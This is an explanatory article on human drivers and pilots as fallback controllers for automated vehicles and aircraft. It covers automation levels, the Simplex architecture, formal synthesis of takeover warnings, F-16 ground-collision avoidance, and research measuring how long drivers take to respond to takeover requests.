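# Human drivers and operators as fallback controllers for automated systems

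## What does it mean for a person to be the backup controller?

Many automated systems depend on a person to take over when the automation reaches its limits. Drivers of cars that steer themselves on motorways have this job, as do airline pilots, power plant operators and the control-room staff who help driverless taxis. In control engineering, a backup controller takes over when the main controller can no longer keep the system safe. It is usually a small program, simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically what it will do, but they have no such proof for a person in the same role.

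Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads. Roadworks close a lane ahead, and the software cannot follow the temporary markings. A chime and a message, together called the takeover request, tell the driver to take the wheel. The time left before the car reaches the point where its software stops coping is the time budget. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener cite a literature survey that considers ten seconds suitable for most situations. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres every second, so with a ten-second budget the request comes about 360 metres before the roadworks.

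The driver puts the book down, looks up, works out what is going on and then steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines the takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel. Other researchers measure only until the hands touch the wheel, but Liang and colleagues reject this because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations. In one experiment in their review, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average. In that time the car would cover 130 of the 360 metres, leaving about 230 metres in which to change lanes.

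If the driver does nothing, the car may perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down and usually stops in its lane or at the side of the road.

The takeover time marks only the start of human control, and a driver who has just turned the wheel may still not know what is in the next lane. Wintersberger and colleagues therefore split the handover into two steps. Control is "sufficient" once the driver is physically able to steer and set the speed, and "full" once the driver also understands the traffic situation. They suggest measuring the second step by whether the driver has looked at the road and mirrors, or by how steadily the car moves after the takeover. They also separate scheduled handovers, such as the exit at the end of a motorway stretch, from imminent ones. The car can prepare the driver for an exit well in advance, but it can't warn of roadworks missing from its map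 until its sensors detect them.

### Watching, and responding on request

A driver's duties as backup depend on the car's level of automation. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, published jointly in 2021 by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, and the standards body ISO, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road all the time. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as dense motorway traffic, and monitors the road itself. The driver may read but must take over when requested. At Level 4, the car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself when it runs into its limits, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over.

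| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | Driver | Car | Car |
| Who notices that the automation cannot cope | Driver, often with no signal | Car, which then issues a request | Car |
| Who then makes the situation safe | Driver, at once | Driver, within the time budget | Car |

The driver is a backup at both Level 2 and Level 3, but the two jobs have little in common. A Level 2 driver does what psychologists call supervisory control, which means monitoring a machine and occasionally correcting it. If the car misreads a lane marking and drifts towards a barrier, there may be no chime, so the driver has to notice the error. The longer that takes, the less time is left to correct it. A Level 3 driver gets a signal when it is time to act, but may not have looked at the road for half an hour. Experiments on how quickly people respond to a chime therefore provide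 little evidence about how often they notice silent errors, and good results on detection would not show that a driver who has been reading can be driving again in five seconds.

According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry trade association, the driver has no obligation to monitor the road or the automated feature while a Level 3 feature is on, but a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving.

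In real failures, the distinction between watching a system and waiting for its warning is somewhat less clear. In one example from the ISO and SAE taxonomy, a camera fault disables a Level 1 steering aid, and the warning appears just as the aid switches itself off, so the driver has no time to prepare. In another, a tyre bursts on a Level 3 car, and the driver is supposed to feel that something is wrong and take over. So even a Level 3 driver keeps some responsibility for detecting faults that anyone in the seat would notice.

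According to the same document, Level 3 still needs a person because the car cannot pull over by itself every time it needs to. Some Level 3 cars can do so when there is a free hard shoulder, but the driver must handle the remaining cases. After requesting that the driver take over, the car must keep driving for "at least several seconds." If the driver still does not respond, a separate vehicle function may stop the car in its path.

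The levels of driving automation assign roles, and the taxonomy explicitly defines a role as the part a person should play, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver under the standard. This is a reasonable way to classify products and duties, but it does little to help an engineer who has to show that the car will not hit a barrier, because that depends on what the driver actually does.

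### The Simplex architecture and the proof horizon

Control engineers used backups so they could run sophisticated controllers that flew or drove well but were too complex to prove safe. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, and Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, sums up its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". An unverified main controller does the everyday work while a monitor checks its commands. Before safety is lost, the monitor hands control to a simple backup controller whose behaviour engineers have proved in advance.

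Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and was new when the aircraft was introduced. Its secondary controller builds on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by then. The normal software should keep the 777 within the range of conditions from which the older laws can stabilize it.

The backup does not have to be as good as the main controller. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) treat this difference as fundamental to the design, in which the safe controller is made less capable so that people can analyse its behaviour. It might only brake hard or make a drone hover.

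The difficult part is knowing when to switch. The monitor has to check more than whether the next moment is free of collisions. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state is bad it may be too late to act. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken the rule against collisions, but no controller can prevent the crash.

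A car heading straight at an obstacle at speed v, braking with constant deceleration b, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. It is safe only while the obstacle is farther away than that. At 130 km/h, with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 82 metres. If the backup takes a time τ to start braking, the car needs a further v × τ, which at this speed is 36 metres for each second of delay.

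Engineers call the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe the recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines them as a set with a useful property: if the backup takes over anywhere inside the set, the system stays inside it from then on. The monitor then has a manageable task, which it repeats in every control cycle:

1. It predicts where the system will be one cycle later if the main controller's command goes through.
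2. If that state is recoverable, it lets the command through.
3. If not, it switches to the backup, which can still rescue the system because the present state is recoverable.

A system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, whatever the main controller commands. A good backup therefore shortens the proof horizon, which is how far ahead the main controller must be shown safe before something else guarantees safety. Engineers only have to show that the main controller is safe until the switch to the backup, rather than for the whole trip in any traffic it might meet. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the monitor switches when the system could leave the safe region within the next update period, which for a computer is typically a fraction of a second.

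The guarantee must then hold after the switch. Hobbs and colleagues show how a short calculation can cover unlimited time. The monitor simulates the backup's manoeuvre for a fixed number of seconds and checks that the path breaks no safety limit and ends in a "backup set", a group of states in which the system can remain safely for good. A car standing still in a safe place is in such a set, so the simulation can end there. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer, so a backup that reaches safety quickly is easier to check.

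This machinery does not accommodate a human backup as it stands, even in the version by Mehmood and colleagues, which does not require engineers to prove the backup safe in advance. In that version both controllers may be faulty. The backup proposes a complete plan, for a car perhaps "steer to the roadside and stop", and the monitor accepts the plan only after checking it by simulation. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. This requires a plan to exist before anyone needs it, and a driver who is reading a book does not provide a plan for the next eight seconds of steering that the monitor could check. A safety proof for a human backup therefore has to use a model of what drivers do, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

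The Simplex architecture has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. In a Level 3 car, the automation is both the main controller and the monitor, and the driver is the backup. The automation's proof horizon therefore has to run from when the car detects that it has reached its limit until the driver is in control. That handover takes seconds, whereas a program could take over in a fraction of a second. At Level 2, the driver is both the monitor and the backup, and has to decide that the main controller is failing and then replace it.

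It is odd to make a person the backup, because the engineering literature usually treats people as a part of the system that needs one. Sha lists human operators with highly complex software as components that nobody can verify and that the architecture must guard against. In one of his examples, a surgical patient controls a morphine pump by pressing a button, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient presses. Hobbs and colleagues open with a case from May 2016, in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the main controller and the machine was the backup, the reverse of the arrangement for the driver reading on the motorway.

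### What a backup has to supply

A proof can rely on a backup controller, human or not, only if the controller is available when control passes to it, acts within a known time, and succeeds from the state in which it receives the system.

A backup controller must be available, which is easy to overlook when the backup is software. The safety guarantee in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) holds only if the backup and the monitor run in every control cycle, and a crash of the operating system beneath them is enough to void it. Sha also requires what he calls protection, which means that faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one. A backup program can be isolated on separate hardware, but a driver can't be, and the main controller weakens this human backup even when nothing malfunctions. The better the car drives, the more reason the driver has to pick up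 a book, and a person who has stopped controlling the car can lose track of what it is doing, which researchers call being out of the loop.

Engineers have to know the takeover time because the monitor uses it to decide how early to switch. If the car allows only for the average, many drivers will take longer, and the car travels 36 metres in each extra second. Wintersberger and colleagues note that studies often report a minimum or a mean, although the maximum, or a high percentile, may be what matters for safety. Engineers can often calculate a worst-case time for a program, but it is much less clear whether a person has one, short of never responding.

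A person may have an advantage over an automated backup in succeeding from the handed-over state. A verified backup that can only brake will stop in front of a crash scene, while in one of the taxonomy's examples the driver takes over, steers around it and continues the trip. But Hobbs and colleagues stress that the existence, size and shape of the set of recoverable states all depend on which controller is acting, so an alert driver and one who has just looked up from a page do not have the same set. The car also keeps moving while the driver gets ready, so the driver must be able to recover from the situation at the first turn of the wheel, 130 metres further on in the example above. By then the gap in the next lane may have closed.

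## What must a safety proof assume about that person?

A safety proof for a car that hands over to its driver must assume something about the driver, if only that he or she will be in control within a certain number of seconds of the request. Li, Sadigh and colleagues formalized such an assumption in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014). With Level 3 driving in mind, they asked whether software could construct a controller that drives alone most of the time and calls the driver only when it has to, early enough for the driver to take over.

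Li and colleagues use reactive synthesis, in which engineers write down the rules a controller must obey and a program either builds a controller that obeys them in every situation or reports that none exists. The rules are formulas of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always", "eventually" and "in the next step". A specification is usually a conditional: if the surroundings behave in certain ways, the controller will do certain things. Li and colleagues use a restricted class of formulas because, for the full language, the time needed to decide whether a controller exists can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

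Often no controller can meet the specification, because the program treats the surrounding traffic as an opponent that, with enough freedom, can box the car in or block its sensors. Li and colleagues bring in the driver for these cases.

### Three controllers and one number

The model consists of an automatic controller, an advisory controller and a human operator, the driver. Each is an automaton, an abstract machine that reads an input at every step, produces an output and moves to its next state. The advisory controller has one output, a signal called *auto*. While *auto* is true, the automatic controller may drive, and when it turns false, the driver must take over. The driver has the same inputs and outputs as the automatic controller and can overwrite its commands at any time, with or without a request, by pressing a pedal or taking the wheel.

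Li and colleagues require four things of the combination:

- Monitoring: the advisory controller decides from what has happened so far, up to the latest input, and never from a prediction.
- Minimally intervening: it calls the driver as seldom as possible, because frequent calls would demand constant attention and cancel the benefit of the automation.
- Prescient: it sets *auto* to false at least T steps before any unsafe state. T is a positive whole number that represents the driver's response time, and it can differ from driver to driver.
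- Conditionally correct: the automatic controller avoids unsafe states while *auto* is true, and for another T − 1 steps after it turns false.

Suppose a step lasts one second and T is 10. The car then calls the driver at least ten steps before it could reach an unsafe state, and the automation keeps it safe for nine of them. The driver has to be in control for the tenth.

### How the algorithm decides when to warn

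The algorithm takes the specification and T as inputs.

1. The program tries to build a controller that satisfies the specification whatever the traffic does. If it succeeds, the car needs no human backup and the algorithm stops.
2. If it fails, there is a counterstrategy, a recipe by which the environment can force a broken rule whatever legal moves the controller makes. The program draws this recipe as a graph, in which each node is a situation and each arrow is a move by the environment together with a legal reply.
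3. The program marks the failure-prone nodes. In some of them the environment has a next move to which there is no legal reply. Others lie on a loop where the environment can hold the controller forever, away from a goal that it must keep reaching. The program shrinks each loop to a single node, so the graph has no cycles left.
4. It deletes the failure-prone nodes and every node within T − 1 steps of one, since a warning there would come too late.
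5. It gives each arrow a weight and looks for the cheapest set of arrows that cuts every remaining route towards failure.
6. Each arrow in the cut becomes an extra assumption, of the form "in this situation the environment does not make this move". Under these assumptions a controller does exist, and the program builds it. The advisory controller is a small monitor that sets *auto* to false as soon as the environment breaks one of them.

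The weights balance the chance of failure against the inconvenience to the driver. An arrow that leads straight into a failure-prone node weighs 1. Any other arrow weighs p × d / c, where c is the number of moves open to the environment, d is the number of steps to the nearest failure-prone node, and p is a penalty the engineer chooses. Dividing by c reflects a simplifying assumption that each of the environment's moves is equally likely. Multiplying by d gives earlier warnings a larger weight, because they would leave the driver in control for longer. With p = 0.05 and four possible moves, a warning six steps from failure weighs 0.075, and a warning two steps from failure weighs 0.025.

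Other things being equal, the optimisation selects the latest warning that T permits. If T is too small for the driver, nothing else in the algorithm compensates.

Li and colleagues use the example of a two-lane road, with even-numbered squares from 2 to 10 in one lane and odd-numbered squares from 1 to 9 in the other. Car A, which is automated, starts on square 4 and has to follow car B, just ahead on square 6. Car C is behind them in the other lane, on square 1. Cars A and C can advance two squares in a step, and car B only one. Car A's sensors cover two squares ahead unless another car blocks the view. The rules forbid collisions and require car A to keep car B in view.

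No controller can guarantee that car B stays in view. If car B advances to 8 while car C jumps to 5, car C can cut in on the next step and hide car B, whether car A has stayed on 4 or moved up to 6. For T = 1, the algorithm finds three moves that the traffic must not make from the starting position. The first is the one above. In the other two, car B stays on 6 while car C advances to 3 or 5, which can lead to the same failure in more steps. If the traffic avoids all three, the automatic controller provably keeps car B in view. Otherwise, car A calls the driver.

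With T = 1, the automation does not have to stay safe for any further steps, so the driver has to be ready almost at once. A slower driver cannot have a longer warning from this position, because the proof requires every failure-prone node to be at least T steps from the start, and one here is a single step away. The theorem therefore does not cover T = 2.

### Where the guarantee stops

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns either a fully automatic controller or a combination that meets all four criteria. The criteria concern the call to the driver and the automatic controller, not what the driver does. Li and colleagues allow the human automaton to be "any arbitrary relation" between inputs and outputs, which includes a driver who is asleep as well as one who brakes smoothly. After the T − 1 safe steps, they assume that the driver takes over. The guarantee also lapses when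 a driver grabs the wheel without being asked, because the driver's commands then replace the ones that the program built.

Taking over on time isn't enough either. If the car in the example with ten one-second steps is approaching a fixed barrier at 130 km/h, a driver who takes control after nine steps, the last permitted moment, may have no more than 72 metres left. The car needs about 82 metres to stop. This situation still counts as safe in the model, because outside a loop a situation is unsafe only when the very next move can break a rule. The driver may be able to steer around the barrier, but none of the four criteria requires that a skilled driver be able to avoid a crash after the handover.

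The counterstrategy defeats every legal sequence of moves, and in the model the driver has the same moves as the automation. If car C follows the counterstrategy, a driver who obeys the same rules will lose sight of car B too. A driver can help only if the traffic is less hostile than the worst case, or if the driver has an advantage that the model leaves out, such as seeing farther than two squares.

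Engineers would write the whole arrangement as an assume-guarantee contract, in which each party promises something on condition that the other does its part:

- The automation guarantees that the car enters no unsafe state while *auto* is true, or in the T − 1 steps after it turns false.
- The proof assumes that the driver is in control by then and, from whatever state he or she inherits, keeps the car out of unsafe states.

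The car is safe if both lines hold. Li and colleagues prove the first line but assume only the timing in the second. Concluding that the car is safe also requires the rest of the second line.

A conditional promise is kept whenever its condition fails. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* with a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by injuring a player. Similarly, a car with the specification "if the driver takes over, no crash" satisfies it whenever the driver fails to take over, even if the car then drives into a barrier.

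Bloem and colleagues want a system to be correct when its assumptions hold, to do as well as it can when they fail, and to help the other party fulfil them. In a car, doing as well as possible when assumptions fail is a reason to stop if the driver stays silent, and helping the driver fulfil them is a reason to make the request hard to miss. They also recommend scepticism towards any assumption about a component whose work a human operator does.

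With a verified machine backup, the second line of the contract is a theorem.

| What the proof needs | Driver as backup | Verified machine backup |
|---|---|---|
| The backup takes over in time | Assumption: within T − 1 steps | Follows from the switching rule, within one control cycle |
| The backup can still succeed from the state it inherits | No check | The monitor checks in every cycle |
| The backup then keeps the system safe | Assumption | Theorem, for every recoverable state |

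Mehmood and colleagues go further and prove that their version of the Simplex architecture is safe whatever commands its two controllers issue. The proof works by induction. The first stored plan is safe indefinitely, and the monitor replaces a stored plan only with another that is also safe. This still requires a correct monitor, a safe plan at the start and an accurate model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system departs significantly from its model. The assumptions behind machine backups concern things like brakes and tyres, which engineers can measure and allow a margin for, whereas a driver's state can change between one request and the next.

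### Putting a model in place of the assumption

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by replacing "any relation" with a description of how people behave. Li and colleagues left this to future work and pointed to a probabilistic driver model that Sadigh and others had built from data.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) models a person as approximately maximising a reward function, a score for how desirable each course of action is. The function is learned from demonstrations. Because people find it hard to demonstrate what they want from some systems, Sadigh also developed a method in which they see two trajectories and choose the one they prefer. The learned function can be wrong for a particular driver, and a driver's attentiveness varies from day to day, so the software also updates its estimate while it interacts with the person.

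Sadigh then tests the safety of the combined system by disturbance analysis, which examines what happens when the person departs from the learned function. The resulting guarantee covers only departures up to the size the analysis allows for. Sadigh also introduces a specification language whose rules can include probability models, which makes uncertainty about people explicit. Much of this work models drivers who share the road with an automated car, rather than drivers responding to a takeover request. When no controller can satisfy the specification, Sadigh's procedure diagnoses the conflict and transfers control to the human or another supervisor, which relies again on the earlier assumption about whoever takes over.

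In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) learned their model from a simulated driver. They used ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds, to simulate following another car on a single-lane road. A learning algorithm gave the simulated driver sequences of inputs, each one of four levels of time headway (the gap to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed), and recorded the resulting accelerations. From these it built an automaton with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each headway level in each state.

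Hajnorouzi and colleagues then set up a safety game in which the automation must keep the following car behind the leader all the way to the destination, whatever the modelled driver does. The software tool UPPAAL computed a winning strategy, in which the automation leaves the driver alone when the gap is comfortable, gives a hint when risk rises, and brakes when the situation becomes critical. In a simulated run, the headway reading had dropped to zero and the modelled driver chose to accelerate, so the automation braked instead.

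The strategy is guaranteed to work only if the driver behaves like the 13-state automaton. The automaton is deterministic, so the same history of inputs always produces the same response. Hajnorouzi and colleagues added its timing by hand and did not record real drivers, although the ACT-R driver model they adapted had been validated earlier. Their framework includes a loop that tests the strategy against the full cognitive model and refines the automaton after each failure, but they have not yet applied the refinement step. They acknowledge that the method still needs trials with people.

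They defend learning from a simulation by arguing that the algorithm can probe rare and dangerous behaviour that driving logs may not contain. That is an advantage, but the algorithm can only find behaviour that the simulation can produce. Their simulated driver watches the car ahead continuously, so the model provides no information about a driver who has been reading a book for half an hour.

### The pilot as the untrusted controller

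The difficulty largely disappears when the person is the main controller and the machine is the backup, because the proof then needs no model of the person. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the safety mechanism can treat the main controller as a black box, whether it is a neural network or a pilot.

Their example is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which rescued the unconscious student pilot in May 2016. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the system uses precise navigation, data on the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires the system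 to activate only when it has to, much as Li and colleagues want a car to call its driver only when necessary.

The 2016 flight also shows the risk of making safety depend on a person's response. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed an order to recover at 12,500 feet. Just above 11,000 feet, a warning voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude," and the instructor repeated his order at 11,000. He was shouting it a third time when the automatic recovery began. The student had passed out and could not respond to any of these requests to resume control.

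Lockheed Martin's page, from around 2019, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. A later news report, EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, also lists 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s, one of them flown by a pilot who became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The US Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, published in 2026.

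A count of Auto GCAS saves leaves out the times the system acted too late or when it shouldn't have, so it doesn't give a failure rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents.

Li and colleagues considered this arrangement for cars but rejected it, because they believe engineers can hardly model a driver's surroundings fully enough for an automatic controller to override the driver safely. Hajnorouzi and colleagues do let their automation override the driver, in a simulation with one lane and one other car. The F-16 system has the advantage that the ground doesn't move from its mapped position, and pulling up is nearly always the right response to an imminent impact. On a motorway other cars move, and hard braking can cause a collision from behind. If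 engineers had one manoeuvre that reliably made a car safe in all the traffic it might meet, the car could also perform it on reaching its own limits, and would not need the driver as a backup.

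## How long do drivers take to respond to a takeover request?

The safety proof by Li and colleagues requires a value for T, the driver's response time, which the engineer must supply. Nearly all measurements of this time come from driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else. It then signals the participant to take over, and the experimenter records the time until the steering wheel or brake pedal moves.

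### A typical experiment

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, ran an experiment at BMW whose scoring rules many later researchers copied. Thirty-two BMW employees, averaging about 28 years old, each sat in a full-size car body on a moving platform, facing a 180-degree projection of a three-lane motorway. The simulated car drove itself at up to 120 km/h and could overtake slower vehicles.

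Gold and colleagues told participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless they received a takeover request. The researchers kept participants occupied with a visual search task that had a running score. Half did the task on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console.

After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed crashed vehicles blocking the right-hand lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the instrument panel. One group had five seconds before they would hit the wreck and the other had seven, which at 120 km/h is 167 or 233 metres. The middle lane was empty, so drivers could either stop or steer around the accident. Gold and colleagues excluded four participants because eye tracking showed that the accident had caught their attention, and analysed the other 28.

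The average times below are measured from the takeover request. The standard deviations show how much drivers differed. The row for the first input of either kind comes from the review by Liang and colleagues.

| | Budget of 5 s | Budget of 7 s |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s (standard deviation 0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
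| First input of either kind | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left for the manoeuvre | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over acted about 0.8 seconds later than those given five, so they gained only 1.2 seconds for the manoeuvre itself. The drivers given five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse afterwards.

For comparison, other participants drove the same route by hand without a warning. In the five-second version, four of them reacted on average 1.23 seconds after the accident came into view. Gold and colleagues excluded a fifth driver, who had acted 3.7 seconds before the accident was visible. Four drivers are too few for a precise figure, but these four, who were already watching the road and steering, took little more than half as long to react as the drivers who had been using a screen.

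### Where the clock starts and stops

Gold and colleagues counted a driver as having responded once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved 10% of its travel. They treated smaller movements as accidental or as attempts to keep the car steady. Other experimenters use different measures, such as the steering wheel's acceleration, and some count any input.

Larger differences arise when experimenters measure different events. The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as lasting until "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean the moment the driver puts their hands on the wheel or presses a button, and others take it to mean the driver's first deliberate input.

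*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists an experiment in which drivers were reading a magazine. Their eyes returned to the road after about 1.4 seconds, but their hands took between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to reach the wheel. The measured response time therefore depends heavily on which of these movements the experimenter times.

The starting point for measuring response time can be ambiguous too. Favaro and colleagues point out that a visible construction site or blocked lane is also a warning, so it may speed up a response that the experimenter attributes to the chime. They also distinguish requests made when the automation stops from requests made some seconds earlier. In one experiment they list, the car kept driving itself for ten seconds after the request, which gives the driver less reason to hurry.

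### What lengthens and shortens the average

The largest collection of takeover times is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). It pools 520 times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, each time being the mean or median for a group of drivers. They averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The highest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

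Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect. They then looked for correlations across all the studies, and finally fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The model predicts a response time of 2.15 seconds for its baseline case, a Level 3 driver who is doing a visual task with nothing in their hands, hears an audible request in an urgent situation, and does not have to consider other traffic.

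| Condition | Change within experiments | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not in the model |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Not in the model |
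| Audible request instead of a visual one alone | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibrating request instead of a visual one alone | −1.41 s | −0.44 s |
| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s | Not in the model |

The within-experiment figures for traffic, anticipation, sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies. That may be one reason the model's estimates for sound and vibration, which use all 520 values, are much smaller.

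The model adds up effects on the logarithm of the takeover time, so in seconds the effects multiply. For the baseline driver, the sum is

ln(time) = 1.0620 + 0.2850 − 0.2129 + 0.0975 − 0.4658 = 0.7658.

The five terms are the starting value, Level 3 automation, an audible request, a visual task and high urgency. Taking the exponential of their sum gives a response time of 2.15 seconds. Holding a device adds 0.2310 to the sum, which multiplies the time by 1.26, and traffic multiplies it by 1.20. A driver holding a device in traffic needs 3.25 seconds when urgency is high and 5.2 seconds when there is none.

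It is fairly clear that a handheld device matters so much because drivers must move their arms back to the driving position. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the tablet and the fixed screen, but they had only 28 drivers, split between two positions and two time budgets, so they could easily have missed one.

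Many published average response times are too short because participants had practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, and people responded about a second faster the second time. A driver whose car has worked without trouble for six months is more like a participant taking over for the first time.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found six experiments that compared younger with older drivers, some with average ages about 50 years apart. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may be more cautious and take over quickly even when they don't have to. They may also become less absorbed in other tasks. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 seconds if they were old.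 In another, older drivers were slightly faster in five of six combinations of traffic and task.

### What later reviews add

Later reviews support most of the findings of Zhang and colleagues, whose search ended in December 2018, but disagree on some details. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks occupying the eyes and mind delayed drivers, and tasks also occupying the hands delayed them more. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, hand movements such as tapping a screen had no significant effect of their own. The two results are compatible if the delay comes mainly from having to put something down, but this cannot be tested with the 2024 categories, which do not separate a phone in the hand from a touchscreen on the dashboard.

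McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues reviewed much of the same literature in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, published the same year as Zhang and colleagues' paper. Both groups found that the time budget, repeated exposure and handheld tasks influence takeover time. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers responded more slowly when the request was only visual, but McDonald and colleagues list the type of request only among the factors that influence how people drive after taking over.

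*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a more recent meta-analysis of 19 experiments, supports Zhang and colleagues on this point. Drivers generally responded faster to vibration than to a visual request, particularly when their eyes were busy. Combining vibration with other signals could speed them up further. Drivers often responded faster to vibration at the hands than in the seat, though this depended on the situation.

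But the gain may be smaller than 1.41 seconds. One experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues tested seven combinations of signals. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request, 1.97 seconds when it came with a sound, and 1.95 seconds when it came with sound and vibration. Drivers on the phone took 2.56, 2.11 and 2.22 seconds for the same three requests. Adding sound saved about 0.45 seconds in both cases, and adding vibration made almost no further difference.

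Favaro and colleagues found that drivers can miss a visual request, which is a reason not to rely on one. They put 40 people in a simulator, told them to watch the road, and then had the automation disengage with a sound and an icon on a 10-inch screen in the centre console. Half of the participants reported not seeing the icon.

Liang and colleagues identified 23 factors that affect takeover time. They did not calculate a new average, partly because they think no single figure can apply to all situations. Experimenters also vary so many factors at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

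### What drivers can do and what they choose to do

Because takeover time is linked to the time budget, it is hard for an engineer to set the budget by measuring how long drivers take. Zhang and colleagues explain the link with a distinction from braking research between how fast drivers can react and how fast they are motivated to react. A driver with fifteen seconds may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel.

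Longer time budgets lengthen takeover times only up to a point. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget, 2.98 seconds with seven and 3.47 seconds with eleven, but fell to 3.08 seconds with fifteen. In another, drivers took 1.75 seconds with a four-second budget and 1.79 seconds with seven.

Drivers take longer to respond when there is no time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no danger ahead, as at a planned motorway exit. The drivers were either reading a newspaper or monitoring the automation before the request. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal (2017), an insurance trade publication. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 930 metres in 25.7 seconds.

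In Eriksson and Stanton's study, drivers without a second task took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to regain control, while distracted drivers took between 3.17 and 20.99 seconds, according to Jalopnik's *What You Can Do In The 26 Seconds It Takes To Regain Control Of Your Autonomous Car*. Eriksson and Stanton still found that reading made drivers slower and more variable overall. A range depends only on the fastest and slowest drivers, so it can be wider in the group that is faster overall. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, puts the typical extra delay without time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver is doing.

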